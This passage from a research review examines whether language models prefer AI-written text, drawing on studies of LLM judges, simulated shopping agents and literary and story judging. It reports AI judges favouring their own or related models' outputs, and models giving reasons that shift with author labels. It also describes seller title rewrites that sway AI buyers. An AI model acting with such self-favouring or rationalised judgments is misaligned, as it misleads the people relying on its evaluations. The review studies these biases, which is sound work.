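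The own-model premium is +0.148 on Tan and colleagues' preference scale, which runs from −1 to 1. Halving it to convert to a scale from 0 to 1 gives about seven share points, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 15. The true matching gives a higher premium than any of the 23 others (*p* = 0.04).

Much of this looks like a preference for related models. On the original scale, the readers averaged 0.595 with their own passages, 0.555 with those of the other model from the same company, and 0.393 with those from the other company. The difference between the first two averages equals only two share points. The table also covers only two companies, and each cell uses a different set of questions.

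Żatuchin attributes the premium to prior belief. A background passage written by a model contains claims the model already treats as true, so its later preference for that passage may only reflect agreement with those claims. In the product experiment, the AI-written listings draw on facts from the seller's listings.

Data from Tan and colleagues cast some doubt on this explanation. They asked the models each question without any passage, and kept only the questions where the model's answer differed from the answers in both passages. The general preference for AI-written passages remained. They did not calculate the own-model premium for these questions, but their figures for GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama 2 give a premium between these two models of about six share points both before and after the selection.

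Agreement with a firm belief can't be the main reason for the premium in these data, because GPT-3.5 evidently has no firm belief on a matter when it gives one answer from memory and another in a passage it writes. The passage may still contain something it finds plausible, so the selection does not rule out belief completely.

### Models as judges

Most research on own-model preference concerns models that grade answers, often to decide which of several AI systems is best. The main difficulty is that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

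Earlier studies tried to solve this by looking at questions the judge had answered wrongly. If the judge still voted for its own answer over a correct one, they counted the vote as bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that can't solve a problem will also have trouble recognizing the solution. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge voted for that one.

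They repeated four earlier experiments in this way, including *Beyond the Surface* (2025), making 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also appeared when the wrong answer came from a different source. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

Several of the judges were versions of Laurito and colleagues' selectors, and they differed widely. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B voted for its own wrong answers no more often than for other models' wrong answers. On a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5 72B still voted for its own wrong answers 19 points more often, although that figure is based on only 50 questions. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own weaker news summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' weaker summaries.

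Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, also found that some models favour their own text while others favour text by other models. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers of 20 models, and kept pairs of answers with nearly equal scores. They showed each pair to a judge in both orders and counted how often it chose its own answer both times. From this they subtracted how often it chose one particular answer both times when neither was its own. Eight judges favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

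Seven of the 20 judges were poor at telling a clearly better answer from a worse one, so their figures mean little. Of the other 13, six favored themselves, four favored others and three were roughly neutral. If every judge likes LongCat's answers more than their scores suggest, the baseline also makes LongCat's own votes for them look like self-preference. Żatuchin's method avoids this problem, and comparing how different judges treat the same text would remove it here.

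In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) used tasks where a program can check whether a text follows its instructions. They found no self-preference in four models, but Żatuchin notes that they could not exclude effects below 13 points.

The strongest evidence for an own-model premium comes from newer systems. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so neither its quality nor its general appeal can explain a difference.

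All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moving up one place means beating one more of the seven competitors, so 1.22 places correspond to about 17 share points in direct comparisons. That is far more than the two points in Żatuchin's analysis. Without the two OpenAI judges, the average effect would still be about 11 points.

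Newer models may have a larger premium, but the task was also different. All the competing answers came from models, whereas Laurito and colleagues' selectors never compared their own text with another model's. A medical answer also includes a recommendation about what a doctor should do, and a judge that would make the same recommendation may rank the answer highly even if the style has no effect on it. The researchers have not yet completed a blind review by physicians, which would show whose rankings are closer to expert opinion.

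Adding the models' names made little difference in Ansari and colleagues' experiment, lowering the average preference by 0.09 places. Labels can matter in other settings, however. According to Żatuchin's summary of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), merely labelling a text as the judge's own shifted the scores.

Much of the medical result may also be a preference for related models. Ansari and colleagues included two models from each company and found that judges ranked their company's two answers 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. They write that this average can't separate the two kinds of preference, because it includes each model's ranking of its own answer. But combining it with the 1.22 gives a rough estimate of each. If *P* is a model's advantage with itself and *S* its advantage with its sibling (the company's other model), both relative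 to judges from other companies, then (*P* + *S*)/2 = 1.27 and *P* − *S*/7 = 1.22. This gives about 1.4 places for *P* and 1.2 for *S*, so a model's sibling favoured its answers almost as much as the model itself did.

Awuni and colleagues measured this kind of preference directly, using judges that never saw their own answers. In 9,312 judgments, four families of open-weight models each favored their own family, by between 3.4 points (Llama 3.1) and 8.4 points (Gemma 2). When the researchers compared how one judge treated different families, Qwen 2.5 seemed to have a bias of 16 points and Yi 1.5 none, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family, the estimate was 7.6 points for both.

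The direction of family preference varies between models. In a small comparison in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while Qwen was 2.8 points less favourable to its own than the other judges were. Żatuchin's slightly negative result for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 falls within this range, but one pair of models is too few to confirm or rule out a family preference as large as the one Awuni and colleagues found.

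## Shopping agents choosing among eight listings

Most shoppers choose between different products with different prices and ratings, not between two descriptions of the same lamp. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* comes closer to this. In its simulated shop, a model bought one of eight products, and in one experiment another model rewrote the title of a single product. The new title raised that product's share of purchases by three to six percentage points on average. This isn't directly comparable to the 89% that GPT-4's listings won in the two-way product test, because it is a change in one product's share among eight, while the 89% is a share of choices between two descriptions.

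### The simulated shop

The researchers built an online shop with eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, each with eight real listings from Amazon. The buyer is a shopping agent, an AI model that can act on a website. It sees a screenshot of all eight products in two rows of four, with their titles, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and adds one to the cart. The shop has no product pages, so the title is the only text a seller can use to describe the product.

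In the prompt, a client wants a good office lamp, for example, and has given no other requirements. The buyer must explain its criteria and how well each product met them.

Three models from 2025 served as buyers: Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google). The researchers randomly varied positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored" to see what affected the models' choices. If a model chooses a product 10% of the time, an extra 0.1 stars raises that to about 15% for Claude, 20% for GPT-4.1 and 16% for Gemini. The shop's "Overall Pick" label raises the same 10% to 24%, 20% and 43%, respectively. Claude chooses a product about five times as often when it is in the middle of the top row as when it is in the bottom right corner.

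### Rewriting one title

For the rewriting experiment, each buyer first made 200 purchases per category from the original listings, which were shuffled each time. The researchers then picked one product at random from those with at least some sales. GPT-4.1, acting for the seller, rewrote the product's title, and the buyer made another 200 purchases with the same sequence of arrangements. Prices, ratings and the seven rival listings stayed the same.

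The gain is therefore the product's share of purchases with the new title minus its share with the old one, and the agents never chose between the two titles directly.

| Buyer | Average gain (points) | Standard error | Largest reported gains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.69 | 1.29 | Toilet paper 15.4, iPhone cover 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.64 | 1.32 | Mousepad 21.8, office lamp 16.3 |
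| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.83 | 1.38 | iPhone cover 23.6, toothpaste 9.0 |

For all three buyers, the average rewrite was worth less than an extra 0.1 stars would be to a product with a 10% share.

Of the 24 combinations of buyer and category, 18 showed no statistically significant change. The other six are the gains in the table, although the paper's appendix also describes a 5.3-point gain for the mousepad with Claude as significant. If the averages are simple means over the eight categories, the six gains in the table account for about 90% of the total gain, and the other 18 combinations gained only 0.6 points on average. Claude's other six categories averaged slightly below zero, so at least one rewrite lowered a product's share.

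Some real gains may have gone undetected. If purchases are independent, the share of a product with an eighth of the sales typically differs by about three percentage points between two sets of 200 purchases by chance alone. A true gain of four points would therefore often not reach statistical significance.

The published standard errors are also too small to reflect how much the gain varies between products, so they understate the uncertainty for anyone selling a different product. GPT-4.1's gains were 21.8 and 16.3 points for two products and averaged 1.2 points for the other six, which implies a standard error across products of at least 3.0, more than twice the published figure. The same calculation gives at least 2.2 for Claude and 2.9 for Gemini. With errors this large and only eight products, none of the three average gains would differ reliably from zero. The experiment is good evidence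 that some rewrites work, but weaker evidence that rewriting a title helps in general.

A later version of the study, from December 2025, added newer models as buyers, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. According to Agile Brand Guide's *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, a marketing guide that summarises this version, a single rewrite significantly raised the listing's share in about a third of the combinations, and rewrites raised the share on average with five of the six buyers. Some rewrites reduced sales with individual buyers.

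Newer models also chose different products than older ones did. One fitness watch's share of purchases rose from about 45% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 77% with Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 25% with GPT-4.1 to 6% with GPT-5.1. These changes are much larger than the average gain from a new title, so a seller who tunes a title to one model may lose the benefit when the developer replaces that model.

### What the seller model changed

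MediaCat's *AI shopping agents prefer bot-written copy, study finds* reported the result as a gain from replacing human-written text with AI-written text, and compared it with the 89% from the two-way test. But the researchers took the original listings from Amazon and don't identify who wrote them, so some sellers may already have used a model. Even if people wrote all the originals, the replacement changed more than authorship.

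GPT-4.1 had much more information than a typical copywriter. Its prompt included a screenshot of the shop, the product's features and the sales figures of all the rivals, along with the fact that the buyer was an AI model looking at a screenshot. GPT-4.1 was instructed to make the product more appealing to that buyer without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords.

The paper includes GPT-4.1's full response for one product, a mousepad by the brand Aothia. GPT-4.1 first examined the best-selling rivals and noted that their titles gave the main use first, then the material, size and other features. It criticised the Aothia title for spreading out its most important features.

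The old title began "Aothia Leather Desk Pad Protector" and then listed several other names for the product, such as "Desk Blotter" and "Laptop Desk Pad". The new one began "Aothia Large PU Leather Desk Pad, Non-Slip Waterproof Mouse Pad". GPT-4.1 had moved "waterproof" forward, dropped some of the repetition and added "large". The dimensions were the same in both titles, so "large" is a judgment about a known size, but it states a selling point that the old title left implicit.

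With GPT-4.1 as the buyer, the mousepad gained 21.8 points, mostly from Amazon Basics, MROCO and SteelSeries. It gained 5.3 points with Claude and 2.0 with Gemini. The title may have suited GPT-4.1 best because the sales figures used to rewrite it came from GPT-4.1's purchases. GPT-4.1 may also have favored text written by its own model. The averages over all eight categories don't resolve this, because GPT-4.1's lead over Gemini is only 0.8 points, well within the margin of error.

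The rewrites usually just reworded or reordered features, according to a Columbia Business School summary of the research. But a small change in wording can alter how well a listing matches the client's request. Agile Brand Guide reports that in the December version, the seller model moved "Office" to the front of a lamp's title when the client wanted an office lamp, and added "Fitness" to the title of a watch.

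Rob (2026), in *What biases AI shopping agents to pick your products?*, reports that changing "Floor Lamps for Living Room" to "Office Floor Lamp" in a lamp's listing raised its selection rate by 80 percentage points. This may be the most extreme case in the study. The article is a blogger's explainer, so it is weak evidence for the exact figure, and Rob advises treating the figure as an upper limit. If it is correct, this lamp alone would add ten percentage points to a buyer's average over eight categories.

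A client who asks for an office lamp has good reason to prefer one that the seller offers for offices. The lamp was the same before and after the edit, but the buyer's only information came from the page. A person could have made the same edit, and it would probably have worked just as well. The gain here comes from matching the title to the request and has little to do with AI style.

Two more rewrites would help separate the effect of optimisation from the effect of AI authorship. A person could revise each title using the same features and sales figures that GPT-4.1 received, and a model could reword the titles without knowing the sales or who the buyer was. If the person's titles gained as much as GPT-4.1's, the information would explain the result, but if the model's rewording did, its style would be the more likely cause. The experiment also had no human shoppers, so it can't show whether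 models prefer these titles more than people do.

### From a pair to eight listings

The 89% from the two-way test is a share, 39 points above an even split, while the figures from the simulated shop are changes in share. Each of eight equally attractive products would get 12.5%. But under the formula the researchers used to analyse their buyers, having more options does not by itself make the gain small.

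In this formula, called a conditional logit, every listing *j* has an attractiveness score *U*ⱼ that depends on its price, rating, position and so on. The probability of choosing it is

*P*(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ),

where the sum runs over all the listings on the page. A better text adds a fixed amount to the score, which multiplies the odds of choosing the product (the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of not choosing it) by a fixed factor *m*. A product with share *s* then moves to

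*s*′ = *ms* / (1 − *s* + *ms*).

An 89% share in a pair means odds of 89 to 11, so *m* is about 8.1. The table assumes a buyer that has this preference for AI-written text and weighs ratings as GPT-4.1 did in the shop, where an extra 0.1 stars multiplied the odds by about 2.3. It shows what happens when one seller switches to an AI-written text and nothing else changes.

| Choice | Share before | Share after | Gain (points) |
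|---|---|---|---|
| The same lamp described twice | 50% | 89% | 39 |
| Eight equally good lamps | 12.5% | 54% | 41 |
| A lamp with 4.2 stars among seven with 4.6 | 0.5% | 4% | 3.5 |
| A lamp with 4.8 stars among seven with 4.3 | 90% | 99% | 9 |

The buyer's preference for AI-written text is the same in every row. With eight equally good lamps, the gain from that text is about as large as in the pair. The gain is small when a lamp's rating is so low that the text can't make up for it, or so high that the lamp would almost always sell anyway. For this buyer, an extra quarter of a star on a rival lamp would cancel the advantage of the AI-written text. The example combines a preference measured in models from 2023 and 2024 with a newer model's response to ratings, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not predict any real buyer's choices.

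Sales in the simulated shop were uneven. In some categories, the buyers concentrated on a few products and never chose others. The researchers picked products to rewrite at random, excluding those with no sales, but they could still pick one with only two or three sales out of 200. Such a product might gain few sales even if the buyers strongly preferred the new text.

The same formula can convert the average gains into two-way shares. If a typical product started at 12.5%, a gain of 5.64 percentage points would be equivalent to winning 61% of two-way choices, and the gains with Gemini and Claude would be equivalent to 59% and 56%. On that assumption, the buyers favored the rewritten titles much less strongly than the selectors favored GPT-4's listings, even after allowing for the number of options.

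That would not be surprising, because GPT-4 had written entire listings for the two-way test, whereas GPT-4.1 revised one line and kept most of its content. The buyers also had to compare the products on explicit criteria, while the selectors were told that the two options might do much the same thing. A buyer with prices and ratings to consider may pay less attention to wording. The formula doesn't account for this, because in it a better text always multiplies the odds by the same factor.

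### Related markets

No published experiment appears to have given shopping agents a full page of real products and varied only whether a person or a model wrote one of the listings. Such a test could use the simulated shop almost unchanged, but it would need human-written and AI-written titles based on the same facts, with neither writer knowing what the buyer had chosen before.

In the market in *Toolflation* (2026), the buyers are AI agents that receive a question and choose one of several software tools to answer it. They see each tool under a random code name, with a description of at most 300 characters, and know nothing about its price, vendor or popularity, so sellers can compete only through the description. If people wrote some of the descriptions, this design could show how strong a preference for AI-written text remains among many options when there are no prices or ratings to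 outweigh it.

A real shopping assistant may have to find products before choosing among them. The University of Illinois' *How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations* describes an AI search system that retrieves a set of candidates and then recommends a few. The simulated shop covers only the second step, because all eight products appear on every page. In a real shop, a new product title could also change how often the system retrieves the product.

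The gains also apply to one seller acting alone. The shares of the eight products add up to 100%, so if every seller rewrote their title, the average gain would be zero. Sellers who kept their old titles would probably lose sales to the rest, and those who paid for a rewrite might only keep the share they already had.

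## Literary passages and short stories: conflicting results

When a model chooses between stories, the text is the product itself rather than a description of it. A model that prefers AI-written stories therefore isn't confusing a well-written description with a good product, and may just have different taste from human readers. Two studies from 2026 compared how models judge human-written and AI-written fiction, with conflicting results. In one, 13 models chose between two literary passages without knowing who wrote them, and picked the AI-written one about half the time. In the other, a single model scored short stories and rated the AI-written ones higher on all 11 qualities.

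### Choosing between two versions of one story

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took their human-written texts from *Exercises in Style* (1947), in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They used 30 of these versions in Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a science-fiction version and one in Cockney dialect. GPT-4 wrote each competing version from a prompt containing Queneau's plainest version and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as a haiku.

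The 13 models that made the choices date from 2023 to 2025 and include Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. Laurito and colleagues also used two of these models, Qwen2.5 72B and a version of GPT-3.5, in their experiments. Each model received the plain story, a description of the target style and the two versions, and had to choose the version that matched the style better. In an online panel, 556 people answered the same question for five styles each.

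In blind trials, the models picked GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time, about 6 percentage points less often than people, who picked it 55.3% of the time.

The models had preferences in individual styles even though their overall average was even. They chose GPT-4's science-fiction version in 30 of 38 blind trials, while people split evenly on it. For the average to be even, the models must have leaned toward Queneau in other styles. Each model judged every pair three times under each set of labels. Haverals and Martin gave a model a consistency score of 1 for three identical choices and 0.33 otherwise. The average score of 0.78 means that models made the same choice all three times in about two thirds of cases, compared with a quarter for coin flips.

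Because preferences vary this much between styles, the average is also less certain than the published 95% interval of 46.5% to 52.3% suggests, since that interval treats the trials as independent. If the share of AI choices has a standard deviation of 30 points across styles, the interval for 30 styles is about 38% to 61%. That range is compatible with a moderate preference for either AI or human writing in literary passages generally, but not with one as large as the 78% for product listings.

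The models may also have recognized some of the originals. The prompt mentions Queneau even in the blind condition, and the book is famous enough that parts of it are probably in the training data. In the labeled trials, models favored passages attributed to Queneau, so recognition could have hidden a preference for GPT-4's prose. Few of the human participants could have recognized the originals, since only 8% had read the book.

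A second experiment added GPT-4 to the 13 selectors, and all 14 models wrote their own versions of the 30 styles. Each model then judged every model's versions against Queneau's. Overall, the models chose the AI-written version 54.5% of the time, a slight preference.

### What an author label changes

Other trials used the same passages but labeled one version as Queneau's and the other as GPT-4's. The labels were correct in some trials and swapped in others. The label effect is the share of trials in which the selector chose GPT-4's version when the labels were swapped, minus that share when they were correct. The texts are identical in both conditions, so their quality can't explain the difference.

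| Selectors and labels | Blind | AI text labeled as AI | AI text labeled as human | Label effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people, original labels | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| 13 models, original labels | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| 13 models, "award-winning AI" against "a human" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 |
| 13 models, "AI-authored" against "Human-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 |
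| 13 models, the same neutral labels, no random sampling | 50.5% | 37.4% | 61.2% | 23.8 |
| 14 models judging texts by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 |

With the original labels, the effect was 2.5 times as large in models as in people, and all 13 models showed a larger effect than people did. But those labels named a celebrated author and a brand of software, so they differed in prestige as well as in who wrote the text. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the models with fairer labels. They describe the new effects as comparable in size to the original ones, but they are 31% to 43% smaller, so prestige probably explains part of the original result.

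People saw only the original labels, so the ratio of 2.5 between the models' effect and people's applies only to that wording. With neutral labels, the ratio would stay the same only if people's effect shrank by the same proportion as the models'. If people's effect stayed at 13.7 points, the models' would be about 1.7 times as large.

For some styles, the labels mattered far more than these averages suggest. Models chose GPT-4's Cockney version in 9 of 39 trials when it was correctly labeled and in 35 of 39 when it was attributed to Queneau. People's choices shifted by only 12 percentage points. In the lipogram, a text that must avoid the letter "e", GPT-4 broke the rule nine times. Labeling this version as human-written made models choose it more often (64%, up from 29%) but people less often (18%, down from 39%). The percentages for people are based on about 30 participants in each group.

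Haverals and Martin also compared 5,846 pairs of explanations the models gave for their choices. In each pair, the same model judged the same two passages, once with correct labels and once with swapped labels. In about a third of the pairs, the model switched to the other passage, and its reasons changed too. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction words when the passage was labeled as his and called them excessive when it was labeled as GPT-4's. When a model discussed vocabulary or spelling in both explanations, its argument supported a different passage in 31% of pairs, compared with 9% for clarity. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so the stated reasons may be justifications rather than the actual causes.

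Haverals and Martin suspect that models learn this preference in training, because human feedback teaches them to treat human judgment as the standard and because much of the text they learn from is critical of AI writing. The experiment doesn't test either explanation. It also can't separate favoring the human label from penalizing the AI label, because every labeled trial used both labels.

The neutral labels cut the odds that models chose the AI-written passage by about a third. The same cut would not eliminate the preference for AI-written product listings, since the share of choices going to GPT-4's listings would fall only from 89% to about 84%.

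### Label effects in current models

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested a subtler label on three newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model scored the writing quality of nonfiction texts from 0 to 10, and only the filename changed, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Sergey" or "Document_from_ChatGPT".

Popov first used four texts of his own, including an exam answer and an overview of junior chess in Wales. When a text had an AI name instead of a neutral filename or "Sergey", GPT-6.1 Sol scored it 0.09 points lower on average and Gemini 4 Argon scored it 0.20 lower, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored it 0.12 higher. However, Claude gave the longest text a lower score when it had an AI name.

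A second test used 90 texts written by models from the same three companies. This time, all three judges scored texts lower under AI names than under human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average. For Claude, less than a fifth of the variation due to labels was consistent across texts, so its average is a poor predictor of how a label will affect a particular text.

A penalty of a tenth of a point can change which of two equally good texts scores higher. GPT-6.1 Sol's repeated scores for one text under one label mostly fall within 0.3 points of their mean. If they follow a normal curve, a penalty of 0.09 points would make the copy with the AI name score lower than an identical copy with a neutral or human name about two thirds of the time. The same penalty would rarely change the result when one text is clearly better.

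With neutral filenames, two of the three judges also scored texts from their own company's model higher, GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.34 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 0.55. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored texts from its own company's model 0.28 points lower. For all three judges, the difference is larger than the average effect of an AI name.

### A model that scores short stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human-written stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where users write fiction in response to a premise, with 100 AI-written stories. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 wrote 20 each. The human and AI-written stories used different premises, so they are not matched pairs.

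The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, read one unlabeled story at a time and scored it from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, each in a separate query so that one score could not influence the next. A group of 115 people rated the stories on the same scale, contributing 441 evaluations, about two per story.

People rated the AI-written stories slightly higher on average on all of the 11 qualities except surprise, but only the differences for authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail) were statistically significant. The judge scored the AI-written stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, and gave every AI-written story the maximum of 5 on six of them.

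| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: AI stories | Highest AI share the Llama scores allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 | 79% |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 | 70% |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 | 68% |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 | 66% |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | 57% |
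| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 55% |

The last column converts the scores into something like an AI-choice share. Llama gave whole-number scores and averaged 4.90 for human stories, so at most 10% of those scores were below 5. In a random pair of one AI-written and one human-written story, the AI-written one therefore scores higher at most 10% of the time, and otherwise the two tie. Splitting the ties evenly gives a share of at most 55%.

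The judge's preference on overall creativity is therefore small. Its difference of 0.10 points is no larger than the 0.11 in people's ratings, and it is statistically significant only because Llama's scores hardly vary. The judge and people disagree much more clearly on fluency and novelty. On novelty, the judge favored the AI-written stories by 0.70 points, while people favored them by 0.15.

The result is a preference for AI-written text in general. Tutone and colleagues call it a self-preference bias, but neither Llama nor any other Meta model wrote any of the stories. Llama's scores for the human stories also matched people's scores poorly. The two were unrelated for surprise and only weakly correlated for elaboration, where they agreed most.

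The comparison with human raters also has a flaw. Raters could read the stories in English or Italian, and nine in ten were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was comparing AI-written prose with AI-translated prose, which could have hidden a difference in style.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

The choice of judge probably doesn't fully explain the conflicting results, because Llama 3.3 70B was also one of Haverals and Martin's 13 selectors. Llama could still have been an exception, since their average would be the same if Llama had picked GPT-4's passage 90% of the time and the other 12 models had averaged 46%.

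The writing models differ more. GPT-4 was already old when Haverals and Martin ran their tests, while Tutone and colleagues used some of the best models of late 2025. For product listings, the generator strongly influenced the tilt. The second literary experiment suggests that it matters for literary passages too, since the AI-choice share rose from about 50% to 54.5% when the passages came from 14 models instead of GPT-4 alone. The setting that removes random sampling also changed, but it made almost no difference when the selectors judged GPT-4's passages. None of the 14 generators was as new as GPT-5.2, so the data can't show how much further the share would rise with a model that new.

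The human texts also differ in quality and ambition, which could explain the conflicting results, since Queneau was a celebrated stylist and anyone can post on Reddit. The models' judgments of novelty support this explanation. In the literary experiment, the models credited Queneau's passages with more novelty when explaining their choices, even when the labels were swapped, but Llama scored the Reddit stories well below the AI-written ones for novelty. A model that automatically found AI prose more inventive would have favored it in both cases. This evidence is limited because relatively few of the explanations discuss novelty and all of them come from labeled trials.

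Style imitation could also have worked against the AI-written passages. Unlike a free story, a lipogram has a rule that a generator can break. The selectors also had to judge how well a passage matched a style, and a difficult or eccentric version may do that best. When they commented on clarity, they tended to prefer the AI-written passage, so asking which version was easier or more pleasant to read might have tilted their choices toward GPT-4.

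The remaining explanation is the difference between scoring and choosing. A judge can give two stories the same score even if it leans toward one, and a forced choice would reveal that leaning. The existing data can't test this because neither study had a model do both tasks with the same texts. To test it, Llama 3.3 could score the passages by Queneau and GPT-4, and choose between the Reddit stories and new AI-written stories based on the same premises. If it favored AI-written text only when scoring, the format would be the cause. If it favored AI-written text only against the Reddit stories, the human writing would matter more.

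### Trained readers and general readers

Human readers of fiction also disagree about AI-written text, partly depending on their training. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared excerpts by writers from leading American creative-writing programs with excerpts by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each excerpt was up to 450 words long and imitated the style of an award-winning author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between a human-written and an AI-written excerpt without knowing which was which. The trained writers never judged their own work.

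The results appear as odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI-written excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. In a two-way choice, the second figure is the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the AI excerpt's odds. An odds ratio *R* then corresponds to an AI-choice share of

√*R* / (1 + √*R*).

For trained readers judging the quality of prompted AI, *R* is 0.13, which gives a share of about 27%. The figures for fine-tuned AI come from GPT-4o further trained on all the imitated author's books.

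| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained | Better writing | 27% | 58% |
| General | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General | Better writing | 57% | 70% |

Trained readers clearly preferred the human-written text to AI text produced by ordinary prompting. General readers had no preference on style and favored the AI text on quality, although they agreed with one another little more than chance would predict. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a related paper with 28 expert and 131 lay judges, reports an even higher expert preference for human writing, at 82.7% of cases.

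Both groups favored the AI-written text when it came from fine-tuned models. The trained readers' earlier choices therefore reflect a dislike of the prose that models produce from an ordinary prompt, not of all AI-written text. Both studies of model judges used this kind of prose.

General readers may prefer AI-written stories even to successful human ones. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) took ten winning entries from a competition for very short stories and had GPT-4o extract the premise of each and write a new story from it. When 101 people compared the pairs without knowing who had written which story, they chose GPT-4o's as more enjoyable in 67% of 505 votes. The study used only ten pairs, so the result may not hold for other stories.

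The same readers also chose one of four definitions of kitsch and then judged which story was kitschier. The AI-written story received 59.5% of the votes for kitschier, and 85% among readers who defined kitsch as sentimental or emotionally manipulative writing. Enjoyment varied little with the definition chosen, so many readers must have liked a story they found kitschy. Asking about enjoyment and asking about artistic merit could therefore produce opposite results for the same pair of stories.

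In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) propose that differences between readers explain much of the conflict in this research. They combined five earlier datasets, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers in total, measured 17 features of each text, and estimated which features best predicted each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups, one of mostly nonexperts who gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, and one of mostly experts who cared more about how a story develops its themes and emotions.

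But experts and lay readers in those datasets mostly rated different stories, and the experts' collections contained work by professional authors, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem by having both groups judge excerpts from the same experiment, and the groups still disagreed about prompted AI.

Whether models favor AI-written text more or less than people do can depend on which readers they are compared with. The models Haverals and Martin tested chose GPT-4's passages 49% of the time, six points less than the general readers did. If trained readers had chosen those passages only 29% of the time, as they did for style in the other experiment, the same models would have favored AI-written text 20 points more than those readers. That figure is only an illustration, since it combines two sets of texts. But a magazine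 that used a model to screen submissions would want to know how the model's choices compare with those of experienced editors, which an online panel can't show.

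## Why models lean toward model-written text

A preference for certain prose may explain why a model picks one story over another, but it doesn't explain why a model would pick a lamp because of how its listing is written. Researchers have proposed a halo effect, missing social markers, familiarity, learned shortcuts and a preference for surface features such as length as causes. These causes overlap, since a text can be polished, predictable and free of dialect at once. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as grading answers or ranking search results, rather than from choices between matched AI-written and human-written descriptions of products, papers and films.

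### A halo effect

Laurito and colleagues argue that in some cases the most plausible explanation is a kind of halo effect, in which AI prose improves a model's view of whatever it describes. If the model treats the style as evidence about the item, its preference for AI-written descriptions should shrink when it has better evidence, such as test results.

A halo effect should also raise ratings of qualities that the text doesn't mention. A researcher could have a model rate a lamp's durability from two listings that don't mention it, one written by an AI and one by a person, and see whether the AI-written listing earns a higher rating. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

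The existing evidence mainly concerns whether models respond to style or to the author's identity. In Haverals and Martin's literary experiment, models chose a passage less often when it was labeled as AI-written, so they don't favor text just because it carries that label. This agrees with Yu's objection that models respond to style, not identity. But the halo effect is an incomplete explanation because it doesn't account for why models favor this style.

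### Missing social markers

Human prose often contains traces of the writer's region, class or first language. If models penalize those traces, AI-written text gains an advantage by lacking them. Laurito and colleagues think the models' preference probably comes from both this effect and a response to AI prose itself, but say they cannot separate the two with their data.

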